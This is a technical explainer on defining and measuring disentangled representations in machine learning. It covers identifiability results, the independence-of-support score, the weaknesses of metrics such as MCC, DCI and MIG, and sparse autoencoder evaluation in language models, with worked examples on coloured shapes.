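"Its own coordinate" is still only an intuition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, note that researchers agree on one point, that a coordinate should encode at most one factor. They disagree about whether a factor may occupy several coordinates and whether a linear reader must be able to recover it. The main formal definitions give different verdicts on the coloured shapes:

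| Representation | Statistical independence | Symmetry groups | No causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (s, c) | fails | passes | passes |
| Mixture (2s+c, s+2c) | fails | passes | fails |
| Agreement and colour (s·c, c) | passes | fails | fails |

The last column assumes the causal model in which a hidden design influences both shape and colour.

Statistical independence requires that the joint distribution of the coordinates be the product of their separate distributions:

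P(z₁, …, z_d) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_d)

Many methods train for this property, although real factors are often correlated. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Among the coloured shapes, shape and colour fail the definition because red squares make up 45% of the pictures, but would make up 25% if shape and colour were independent. The recoding (s·c, c) passes because shape and colour agree in 90% of the red pictures and 90% of the blue ones. Training for independence would therefore favour the recoding over the true factors.

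Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of changes to the world, such as moving or recolouring an object. Changes that can be combined and undone form a group, which may divide into subgroups, for example one that switches an object's shape and one that switches its colour. A representation is disentangled with respect to that division if it splits into subspaces that each change under one subgroup and stay fixed under the others. The definition doesn't depend on how often combinations of factors occur, so it still applies when the factors are correlated.

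The subspaces don't have to line up with the coordinates, which is why the mixture passes. It can be written as

(2s+c, s+2c) = s·(2, 1) + c·(1, 2)

Flipping the shape always moves the vector along (2, 1), and flipping the colour always moves it along (1, 2). The representation (s·c, c) has no fixed colour direction, because flipping the colour of a red square moves the vector by (−2, −2), while flipping the colour of a red circle moves it by (2, −2).

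However, whether a representation passes depends on how one divides the group. Suppose the two basic operations are "flip the shape" and "flip both". They still generate every change, but now (s·c, c) passes, because flipping the shape changes only the first coordinate and flipping both changes only the second. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some divisions mix colour with position. They assume that the world has a natural division, which an agent might discover by acting on the world. Their definition therefore doesn't determine what the factors are.

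It does rule out some factors that seem obvious, such as an object's rotations about each of three axes. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. The group of rotations therefore can't be split by axis, and all rotations have to share one subspace.

The causal definition comes from *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018), which applies it to the process that generates the data. Factors may be correlated because they share causes, but no factor may cause another. In the paper's example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in some colours, yet shape and colour still count as separate factors. Wang and Jordan extend the definition to representations, whose coordinates must correspond to factors of this kind.

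If a hidden design determines both shape and colour, repainting an object doesn't change its shape, and the pair passes. The other two representations fail because at least one coordinate depends on both factors. But the pair fails in the other causal model that fits the same percentages, where colour affects shape. This definition handles correlation best of the three, but ordinary data isn't enough to determine whether a representation satisfies it.

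### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Once we have settled on a definition, an algorithm can find the factors in unlabelled pictures only if the factors are identifiable. This means that the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them or rescaling each one.

In a well-known case where this works, several microphones record several speakers, and each recording is a weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the voices, up to order, scale and sign, if they are independent and at most one has a Gaussian distribution. ICA cannot separate Gaussian signals from each other because independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

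In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that independence is no longer enough to recover the original factors if the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, trace the construction behind the proof to work by Darmois in the 1950s. It starts with any two continuous measurements x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other. It replaces x₁ by its rank, from 0 to 1, among all data points, and x₂ by its rank among the data points with the same x₁. Ranks are spread evenly within every such group, so the two new numbers are independent. This method always finds independent components, but the first is just x₁ on a new scale, so a single pixel could count as a factor of variation if independence were the only criterion.

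Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose shape s and colour c are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with even odds. Then s·c and c are also independent, with even odds. One program could receive (s, c) and draw the object. Another could receive (s·c, c), multiply the two numbers to get the shape, and draw the same object. Both would produce exactly the same collection of pictures, so no one could tell from the pictures which program made them.

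The general proof covers any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussians so that every new coordinate depends on every old one. The cloud is round, so its distribution stays the same.
4. Undo the stretching and then the ranking.

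The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, yet changing one old factor changes all of the new ones. A generator that converts the new factors back to the old ones and then proceeds as before produces the same data. There are infinitely many suitable rotations, and collecting more pictures doesn't help identify the original factors.

This leaves open whether the methods work in practice, since real pictures may have structure that a particular architecture favours. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models. They applied six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, to seven picture datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 seeds for each combination of method and dataset. They compared the results with the true factors using six scores.

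The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Neither reconstruction error nor any other label-free quantity tested reliably identified the good runs. When settings were chosen because they had done well on one dataset and score, they did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score with a new seed. This fell to 54.9% when both the dataset and the score changed, barely better than guessing.

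They also found no reliable sign that better-disentangled representations let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because few of the models were well disentangled. The result on random seeds is more damaging, because a researcher without labels couldn't tell which run to trust.

### Labels do not settle it either

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that training on labels need not determine the representation. A classifier consists of an encoder, which produces the representation, and a head, which computes the answer from it. Accuracy depends only on the predictor that the two form together. Sevetlidis proves that the predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every permitted pair of encoder and head that forms the predictor.

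Most interesting properties fail this condition. One can append any quantity q(x) to a representation and let the head ignore it:

new encoder: x ↦ (h(x), q(x)), new head: (u, v) ↦ head(u)

Every prediction stays the same, but the representation may no longer be minimal, invariant or separable. For example, a head that copies s from the pair (s, c) and a head that computes (2a − b)/3 from the mixture (a, b) give identical answers on every picture.

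A narrow bottleneck or a special architecture excludes some combinations, and those still permitted may determine the property. Evidence for a claim about the representation then comes from the restriction or from measuring the representation directly, not from the accuracy. Sevetlidis also mentions earlier work by Roeder and colleagues on conditions that identify a learned representation up to a linear transformation. That would be a strong guarantee for many purposes, but it would not distinguish the pair from the mixture, because each is a linear transformation of the other.

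### What restores identifiability

Every way around the impossibility results adds information or excludes some of the alternatives. Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that use time. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have a variance of 1 in the first minute of a recording. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new independent factors, so data from the first minute alone can't distinguish the originals from the rotated ones. In the second minute, the variance of the first factor rises to 4. The rotated factors now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, while the original factors still are.

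Time-contrastive learning applies this idea to nonlinear mixtures by training a network to predict which segment of the recording a data point came from, which requires the network to learn how the distribution of the factors changes. An auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the hospital that took a scan, can replace the segment number. The variable must change the distributions of the factors enough, and the factors must be independent once its value is known. The coloured shapes would satisfy the second condition if the auxiliary variable were the hidden design.

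Causal representation learning often relies on interventions or on several views of the same scene. If the shape is fixed to "square" and the colour varies, the mixture takes the values (3, 3) and (1, −1). Twice the first coordinate minus the second is 3 in both cases, which reveals the combination that encodes shape. Pairs of pictures that differ only in colour reveal the colour direction, because their representations always differ by a multiple of (1, 2). The extra assumption is that the intervention or the second view leaves the other factors unchanged.

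Sparsity can also identify factors if only a few are active at a time. If two factors are usually zero and almost never positive together, nearly all data points lie on two rays in the coordinates of the mixture, one along (2, 1) and one along (1, 2). An algorithm can then find the factors by finding the rays. This would not work for the coloured shapes, because both factors are always present.

### Independence of support

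Wang and Jordan look for a consequence of the causal definition that one can check without labels, interventions or a second view. They find it in the support, the set of values that occur with positive probability. Suppose that two factors z₁ and z₂ don't affect each other and that a hidden cause C accounts for any correlation. Then

P(z₁, z₂) = Σ_C P(C) P(z₁ | C) P(z₂ | C)

We also assume positivity, meaning that C may make a value of a factor rare but never impossible. If z₁ and z₂ each occur, every term of the sum with P(C) > 0 is positive, so they also occur together. The support of the factors is therefore a full rectangle of combinations, or a box if there are more than two factors, however strong the correlation. Wang and Jordan call this independent support. Roth and colleagues arrived at the same condition separately by asking how far they could weaken the assumption of statistical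 independence.

Shape and colour pass this test because all four combinations occur, though two are rare. (Strictly, positivity fails for shape in the model with a hidden design, because shape copies the design exactly. But colour occasionally flips, which is enough to produce all four combinations.) The mixture clearly fails, since each of its two coordinates can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, but only four of the 16 possible combinations occur.

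The independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures the size of the gap. After rescaling every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, one looks for the point of the full box that is farthest from any value that occurs:

IOSS(Z) = max over u in the box of ( min over z in the support of ‖u − z‖ )

Here "the box" contains every combination of the values that the separate coordinates take. The pair scores 0. For the mixture, the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the places in the box farthest from any point that occurs, at a distance of √2/3 ≈ 0.47.

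A score of 0 doesn't prove disentanglement, because the entangled recoding (s·c, c) also fills all four corners and scores 0. Wang and Jordan do prove an identifiability theorem for continuous factors, which shows that two representations with the same information and box-shaped supports can differ only by reordering the coordinates and transforming each one separately. The theorem also requires several conditions on the function that connects the two representations. For example, if an output of this function depends on a given input anywhere, it must do so everywhere. Wang and Jordan added to these conditions after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

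The scrambled factors in the proof by Locatello and colleagues have exactly the same distribution as the true ones, and therefore the same support. If the true factors fill a square, the scrambled ones fill the same square, and only the further conditions can exclude them. In practice nobody can check these conditions, because they concern the relation between the learned representation and the unknown factors.

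Independent support is far more useful once something else has ruled out nonlinear mixing. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) assumes that a polynomial generates the data from the factors, and uses a polynomial decoder to recover them. This leaves only affine ambiguity, meaning a linear mixture plus a shift. A linear mixture turns a rectangular support into a slanted parallelogram, unless it only reorders or rescales the axes. Requiring independent support as a second step therefore narrows the ambiguity to order, shift and scale.

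The positivity assumption can also fail. Wang and Jordan mention that pictures of animals won't show rabbits in the sea, so they count "rabbit" and "sea" as entangled. But the 3D printer of Suter and colleagues leaves the same kind of gap between factors that don't affect each other. If shape and colour always agreed, the pair (s, c) would occupy only two opposite corners and have an IOSS of 1, worse than the score of the mixture above. An empty region may mean that a representation is entangled, or only that the collection lacks certain pictures.

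### How well the score works

Wang and Jordan tested the score on four image datasets, which they subsampled so that the correlation between the true factors exceeded 0.8. They made entangled versions of the factors by adding a random cubic polynomial of all the factors to each factor. The table shows how often each score correctly ranked the true factors as less entangled than the altered ones. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

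| Score | mpi3d | smallnorb | dsprites | cars3d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSS | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Total correlation | 85.8% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Wasserstein dependency | 95.6% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 96.4% |

Total correlation and Wasserstein dependency both measure how far the coordinates are from statistical independence. On three datasets, total correlation wrongly scores the entangled version as better more than 80% of the time, as one would expect when the true factors are strongly correlated. IOSS is the best of the three measures on every dataset except cars3d, where Wasserstein dependency does better. However, the test favours IOSS, because random polynomials tend to distort a box, and IOSS would miss an entangled representation that still fills the box.

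In a second experiment, they added IOSS as a penalty when training variational autoencoders on data with correlations of about 0.8. The resulting representations were more disentangled than those of four existing methods, according to a score from Suter and colleagues that requires knowing the true factors. A stronger penalty increased disentanglement without noticeably worsening the model's fit to the data.

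With many factors, a finite dataset may not fill the full box. Ten factors with two values each, for example, have 1,024 combinations. Roth and colleagues therefore require only that every pair of coordinates fill its rectangle, which in this example means 45 rectangles with four corners each. They add a reconstruction term because a representation that maps every picture to the same point would also satisfy this requirement. They trained over 20,000 models and report improvements in disentanglement of up to 61% over standard methods, with gains across a range of datasets and correlations.

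### More features than dimensions

All these definitions assume that the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. If a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, no choice of coordinates can separate them completely. For example, three unit vectors in a plane overlap least when they are 120 degrees apart, and even then the cosine between any two is −1/2 rather than 0.

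Three such arrows cancel when all are equally active, so feature strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same point. Even the weakest kind of separability therefore fails unless some combinations never occur.

Sparsity supplies this restriction. If strengths are never negative and at most two features are active at once, every point of the plane except the origin lies either on one arrow or between two neighbouring ones, and its position determines both strengths. A linear readout can still miss an active feature. If the first feature is at 1 and the second at 0.4, the reading along the second arrow is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which falls below a threshold of zero. A decoder must use all the arrows together to recover the second feature.

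More dimensions reduce the overlap but can't remove it. For m directions of length one in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between two of them is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

which gives 1/4 for three directions in a plane. For 7,680 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, it gives a typical cosine of about 0.034. This seems negligible, but the interference adds up. If the overlaps have random signs, 10 other active features of strength 1 disturb a reading by about 0.11, and 100 disturb it by about 0.34. Whether the features are separable in practice depends on how many are active at once.

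The penalty in sparse autoencoders also works well if the true features rarely occur together, but correlated features cause problems. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions, each either on or off. With one dictionary entry for each, the penalty for a red square is 1 + 1 = 2. With a single entry for "red square", pointing halfway between the two directions, it is only √2 ≈ 1.41. If both features are on in 45% of the pictures and both are off in another 45%, adding this entry lowers the average penalty from 1.0 to about 0.74, so training favours merging two factors that the network had kept apart.

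## How separability is scored, and when the scores mislead

Researchers need to know the true factors to check whether training has merged or mixed them, so they usually test their methods on synthetic data and compute a score that compares the factors with the learned representation. Most scores run from 0 to 1, and researchers take a value near 1 as evidence that the representation separates the factors. However, a representation can do almost perfectly on one score and fail on another, and some scores can be high even for pure noise.

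### What each score rewards

Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, list three properties that most researchers expect of a disentangled representation:

- Modularity: each coordinate responds to only one factor.
- Compactness: each factor occupies as few coordinates as possible, ideally one.
- Explicitness: a simple predictor can read the factors from the representation.

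In the shape-and-colour example, storing the shape twice, as (s, s, c), is modular but not compact, because shape occupies two coordinates. The single number 2s+c takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, which identify the four kinds of picture. It is compact because each factor occupies only one coordinate, but that coordinate holds both factors, so it is not modular.

The DCI scores cover all three properties under different names: disentanglement (modularity), completeness (compactness) and informativeness (explicitness). One trains a probe for each factor and records how important each coordinate is to it. For a linear probe, the importance can be the size of the weight. Dividing a coordinate's importances by their sum gives a list of proportions p, and the coordinate's disentanglement is

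D = 1 − H(p) / log d

where d is the number of factors. D is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average in which coordinates with more total importance have more weight. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the coordinates, and informativeness is the accuracy of the probes.

The mutual information gap (MIG) mainly rewards compactness. For each factor, it is the difference between the highest and second-highest mutual information with any single coordinate, divided by the factor's entropy. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, object that a factor split between just two coordinates gets a 0, so MIG can't distinguish it from a factor spread over many.

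R² is the share of each factor's variance that a probe (usually linear) explains, averaged over the factors. The probe can use the whole representation, so R² measures only explicitness.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate. Among all possible pairings, one takes the pairing with the highest total correlation, ignoring signs, and averages:

MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings of Σ |corr(factor, its coordinate)|

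MCC is by far the most popular score. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, searched major conferences for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

We can work out all four scores for the coloured shapes by hand. Shape and colour agree in 90% of the pictures, so their correlation is 0.8. The DCI column contains the disentanglement score for a linear probe.

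| Representation | DCI | MIG | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (s, c) | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture (2s+c, s+2c) | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Agreement and colour (s·c, c) | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

MIG scores the entangled recoding (s·c, c) higher than the true factors (s, c). Colour carries 0.53 bits about shape, so the true factors have a gap of only 0.47. The recoding has larger gaps because s·c, which records whether shape and colour agree, carries no information by itself about either factor. R² scores the true factors and the mixture equally, and MCC scores the mixture only slightly lower.

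The scores also depend on details that papers may not report. The first coordinate of the mixture is positive exactly when the object is a square, and the second is positive exactly when it is red, so a decision tree can predict each factor with a single threshold on one coordinate. Using such a tree as the DCI probe, instead of a weighted sum, raises the mixture's disentanglement score from 0.08 to 1. MIG depends on the number of bins used for each coordinate. With two bins, positive and negative, the mixture scores 0.47, the same as the pair.

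Julka and colleagues propose a replacement, the Exclusivity Disentanglement Index, which needs no bins. It takes each coordinate's strongest relation to a factor and subtracts an average of the weaker ones. But correlated factors lower this score too, and the shape coordinate of the pair would get only 0.47 for modularity. Dapueto and colleagues propose OMES, which compares pictures that differ in one factor. Its rankings of 5,400 models trained by Locatello and colleagues were similar to those from MIG and DCI, but agreed only mildly with those from three other scores. The choice of score can therefore change which model ranks as the most disentangled.

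### How correlation raises MCC

The mixture's MCC of 0.98 is partly a result of the correlation between shape and colour. If ρ is this correlation, then

corr(s, 2s+c) = (2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

By symmetry, the correlation between c and s+2c has the same value, so that value is also the MCC. It is 0.894 if shape and colour are uncorrelated and 0.978 at ρ = 0.8, although the mixing is the same. Someone who trained the same encoder on more strongly correlated data would conclude that it had become better at separating the factors.

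Joshi and colleagues derive a general version for the mixture (s + εc, εs + c), where ε sets the amount of mixing:

corr(s, s + εc) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

Multiplying a coordinate by 2 doesn't affect correlations, so the mixture in the example has ε = 1/2. The formula has its minimum at ρ = −ε, where it equals √(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/2 the minimum is 0.866, so MCC is never lower than that for this mixture. MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1.

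Their proposition states this limit for linearly entangled encoders in general, but the derivation requires ε to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture (s+c, s−c) doesn't meet this condition. Its MCC is

½ · [√((1 + ρ)/2) + √((1 − ρ)/2)]

which is 0.707 for uncorrelated factors, 0.632 at ρ = 0.8, and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Here the correlation lowers the score.

As ρ approaches 1, shape s and colour c become nearly identical, so a coordinate as + bc is close to (a+b)s and correlates almost perfectly with both factors unless a+b = 0. In s−c the weights add up to zero, so the shared part cancels and only the rare disagreements remain. As ρ approaches −1, the exception is instead a coordinate with equal weights, such as s+c. Most mixtures have no such coordinate, so a high MCC on strongly correlated data is weak evidence of separation.

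### Encoders with known answers

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training any networks. They sampled the factors, applied a known transformation to them, and used the result as the representation, so any wrong score had to be the fault of the score. The standard setup had 5 factors and 1,000 samples. They proposed four properties that a good score should have, and every score violated at least one:

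| Score | Unaffected by correlated factors | Reflects which factors are lost | Unaffected by extra coordinates | Near zero for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

When the factors were correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for an entangled encoder. The DCI score, by contrast, fell to almost zero with even moderate mixing, although the representation still contained all the information. R² did not change with the correlation, but only because the encoders in this test kept every factor. If an encoder keeps colour and drops shape, the average R² over the two factors is 0.5 when they are independent and 0.82 when their correlation is 0.8, because colour then partly predicts shape.

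Lost factors are harder to score because some of them are redundant. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current determine the other two. A representation that keeps only temperature and current has lost no information and should score 1, but one that also loses current should score lower.

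They tested this with ten factors, copying some into the representation and dropping the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when nine of ten independent factors were missing, because their version averages only over the pairs it can form. (Dividing by the number of factors would give 0.1.) R² fell in proportion to the loss, as it should. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 after the redundant factor was dropped. But when a factor depended on two others jointly, no score could distinguish dropping it from dropping an informative one. The same problem arises with the coloured shapes if we count agreement as a third factor. A linear probe can't read the agreement from the pair (s, c), so R² is only 2/3, even though the pair still contains all the information.

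Results on how DCI responds to lost independent factors are inconsistent. Joshi and colleagues prove that its disentanglement score approaches 1 however many factors are missing, because a factor that no coordinate predicts has no importance and therefore no weight. They also give an example where the score is perfect even though nine in ten factors are lost. Yet they describe the score as declining steadily in the dropped-factor experiment, possibly because some implementations scale each factor's importances to sum to 1, so that even an unpredictable factor affects the average.

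Extra coordinates can raise or lower a score. Suppose a representation stores an angle as its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but neither correlates with it perfectly. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more coordinates in this way, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many coordinates as factors to 0.65 with ten times as many, although no factors were mixed. For a linear mixture, the DCI score rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the ratio of coordinates to factors grew from 1.5 to 10. This matters for SAEs, which have thousands of features.

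### High scores for noise

Representations made of random numbers can have a high MCC. It was 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples and as many factors as coordinates, and about 0.95 with equal numbers of coordinates and samples. This happens because MCC uses the best match for each factor, and among many random coordinates some will correlate with the factor by chance. R² stayed near zero because Joshi and colleagues computed it on samples that weren't used to train the probe.

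They conclude that the ratio of coordinates to samples determines the inflation, and that MCC is unreliable once the ratio exceeds 0.1. Their own theory doesn't support this as a general rule. It gives a typical best chance correlation of

√(2 log m / n)

for m coordinates and n samples. The number of coordinates enters only through its logarithm, so the number of samples matters much more. At a ratio of 0.5, their table gives 0.48 for this formula, which corresponds to 10 coordinates and 20 samples. For 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives only 0.08.

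The observed 0.83 is also hard to explain by chance matching alone. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that are poor for small samples. But the best of ten chance correlations over 20 samples averages only about 0.4, so something else in the setup may have raised the score. Whatever the explanation, their advice to compare every score with that of a random representation of the same size still applies.

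### Testing instead of correlating

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, replace correlation with a statistical test of whether each coordinate is independent of each factor when all the other factors are held fixed. They compare the results with the pattern the representation is supposed to have, such as "the first coordinate depends only on shape". The T-MEX score is the number of disagreements, so 0 is best.

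For the pair (s, c), the first coordinate doesn't vary with colour among objects of the same shape, and the second doesn't vary with shape among objects of the same colour. With enough data, all four tests give the expected result, and T-MEX is 0. In the mixture, each coordinate also depends on the other factor, so T-MEX is 2. The correlation between shape and colour doesn't affect either score, provided that both colours occur with each shape, which is the positivity condition.

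R² has no such protection. Suppose one factor causes another, with Z₂ = aZ₁ + e, where e is independent noise. A coordinate that perfectly measures Z₁ and nothing else still predicts Z₂ with

R² = a² Var(Z₁) / (a² Var(Z₁) + Var(e))

If the noise is small, the R² for predicting Z₂ is close to 1, even though the coordinate contains no information about Z₂ beyond what Z₁ implies. Yao and colleagues also criticise MCC, but they overstate the problem by saying it would reach 1 for a linear mixture of two factors with arbitrary nonzero weights. For the mixture (2s+c, s+2c), MCC reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation between s and c, and for (s+c, s−c) it never reaches 1.

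In their simulation, the task was to estimate the effect of one variable on another while adjusting for a hidden confounder. The representation was supposed to measure only the confounder, and the data contained two further hidden factors. Yao and colleagues compared a well-trained encoder, an undertrained one, and a copy of the well-trained one into which they had mixed the other two factors:

| Encoder | T-MEX | R², confounder | R², second factor | R², third factor |
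|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

T-MEX correctly ranks the deliberately mixed encoder last, and the error in the estimated effect increased with the T-MEX score. The mixed encoder looks good by R² because it predicts the confounder well and the unwanted factors less well than the well-trained encoder does. The well-trained encoder's T-MEX score of 0.12 is about what false alarms alone would produce, since two tests at a 5% error rate give 0.1 false alarms on average.

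Yao and colleagues also used recordings of groups of three ants from an experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how much ants groom. They trained 2,400 models to detect grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. Models with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the effect than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The models with a T-MEX of 0 were also more accurate on average, so T-MEX may partly measure accuracy here.

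T-MEX counts violations without measuring their size. A coordinate s + 0.001c depends only slightly on colour, but a powerful test with enough data will flag it just as it flags s + c. With too little data, a test may miss a serious violation. T-MEX also requires the true factors, which limits it to the same kinds of data as the other scores.

### More realistic scenes

The gap between R² and MCC becomes large when the images are more complex. For *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) rendered realistic images and videos from known causal variables, in scenes such as a ball rolling up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light passing between materials. They trained four causal representation learning methods on these three image scenes without access to the true variables.

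Average MCC ranged from 0.26 to 0.58, but average R² was above 0.8 for three of the four methods. The gap was largest for a contrastive method, which had an R² of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.43. An encoder trained directly on the true variables scored 0.99 on both, so the variables were visible in the images and the network could represent them separately. On two video scenes, five methods for sequences reached an MCC of only 0.17 to 0.25, with R² between 0.49 and 0.65.

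The contrastive representation evidently contained almost all the information about the factors but did not give each factor its own coordinate. A low MCC can mean that the factors are mixed or that a single factor is spread over several coordinates, as with the sine and cosine. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because two of the image methods are meant to recover only groups of factors, and a third needs many views of the data but the scenes had four. When Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough views, the third method's MCC clearly improved. When they gave it wrong labels for the scenes, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

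### Four concepts in two language models

All these scores require a list of the true factors, which nobody has for language models. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and note that only synthetic studies can compare a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a known dictionary. These comparisons can be very sensitive to the settings. In one experiment with 128 true features, an SAE recovered 98.4% of them when 20 entries could be active at a time, but only 23.4% when 50 could.

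Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, took a middle course by generating sentences with known labels. A grammar produced about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also correlate two concepts, for example by including more sentences that were both positive and about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

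The DCI scores for disentanglement and informativeness were high for every kind of SAE, but completeness was low. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving. This is the same pattern as in (s, s, c), which is modular but not compact. The high disentanglement score may overstate how well the features separate concepts, because Joshi and colleagues found that entangled representations can score higher simply because they have many coordinates.

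Mueller and colleagues then steered the features. For each concept value, such as "science", they chose the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it and set that feature to five times its maximum. A probe on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. Selectivity is the absolute change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the absolute changes in all unrelated ones.

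Given the disentanglement scores, steering was expected to affect little besides its target. But average selectivity, the intended effect divided by the sum of the side effects, was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects together typically exceeded the intended effect. Because the sum covers up to nine other concept values, each side effect can still be fairly small at a selectivity of 0.84. At 0.25, the average side effect would be roughly half as large as the intended effect. A few features were much more selective than the rest.

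The disentanglement score didn't predict the effects of steering, but the features may not be entirely to blame. Setting a feature to five times its maximum takes the model far outside its usual range, which may cause some of the side effects. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the features that detect a concept in the input are rarely the ones that control it in the output, so a feature could be an excellent detector but a poor choice for steering.

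They also steered two features at once and found that the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This additivity does not show that the features act independently. In the mixture (2s+c, s+2c), the effects of two edits add up perfectly even though editing either coordinate changes both decoded factors.

The test was narrow, using artificial sentences and only four concepts, all of them categories. But these limits should have made separation easier, so steering is unlikely to be generally more selective on ordinary text.

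### What a good dictionary of features would need

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, approach the problem from the other side. They ask what a dictionary must be like if people are to explain a model in terms of its features, and arrive at five criteria:

- Non-redundancy: no two features represent the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a feature. (In DCI, completeness means something else, that a factor isn't spread over several coordinates.)
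- Monosemanticity: no feature represents several unrelated concepts.
- No dead units: every feature is active on some inputs.
- Sparsity: only a few features are active on any one input.

The first four requirements amount to a one-to-one match between features and concepts. If the dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts, some concepts must share a feature or have none, and if it has more, some features must be duplicates or go unused. Sparsity is a separate requirement because people can't use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term is clear.

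Since the true concepts are unknown, Zhang and Wang use indirect measures. For monosemanticity, they build on a common procedure that uses two language models. One writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it strongly, and the other uses the explanation to predict when the feature will be active. The usual yes-or-no version of this test can give a perfect score to an incomplete explanation if the feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only one word in 10,000. A random sample of test texts will probably mention neither, so predictions based on the explanation "mentions of Socrates" will all be correct.

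The DAME test asks a judge to order three texts with low, medium and high activation of a feature. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. DAME also separates features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation. This matters because a plain average over features gives a feature that is hardly ever active the same weight as one that appears in almost every explanation.

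Zhang and Wang applied the test to over 600 SAEs. For the most dominant quarter of features, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest, at 5 to 6 percentage points, in TopK and BatchTopK, two designs that fix the number of active features. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest, but not significantly.

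The result survived several checks, including comparisons between features that fire equally often and tests on synthetic data with known concepts. But the result concerns explanations written by a language model, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study in which scores of this general kind were similar for trained and randomised language models. Zhang and Wang also describe dominant features as contributing most to the model's computation, but their dominance measure only captures activation within the SAE, and a feature can be very active without much effect on the output.

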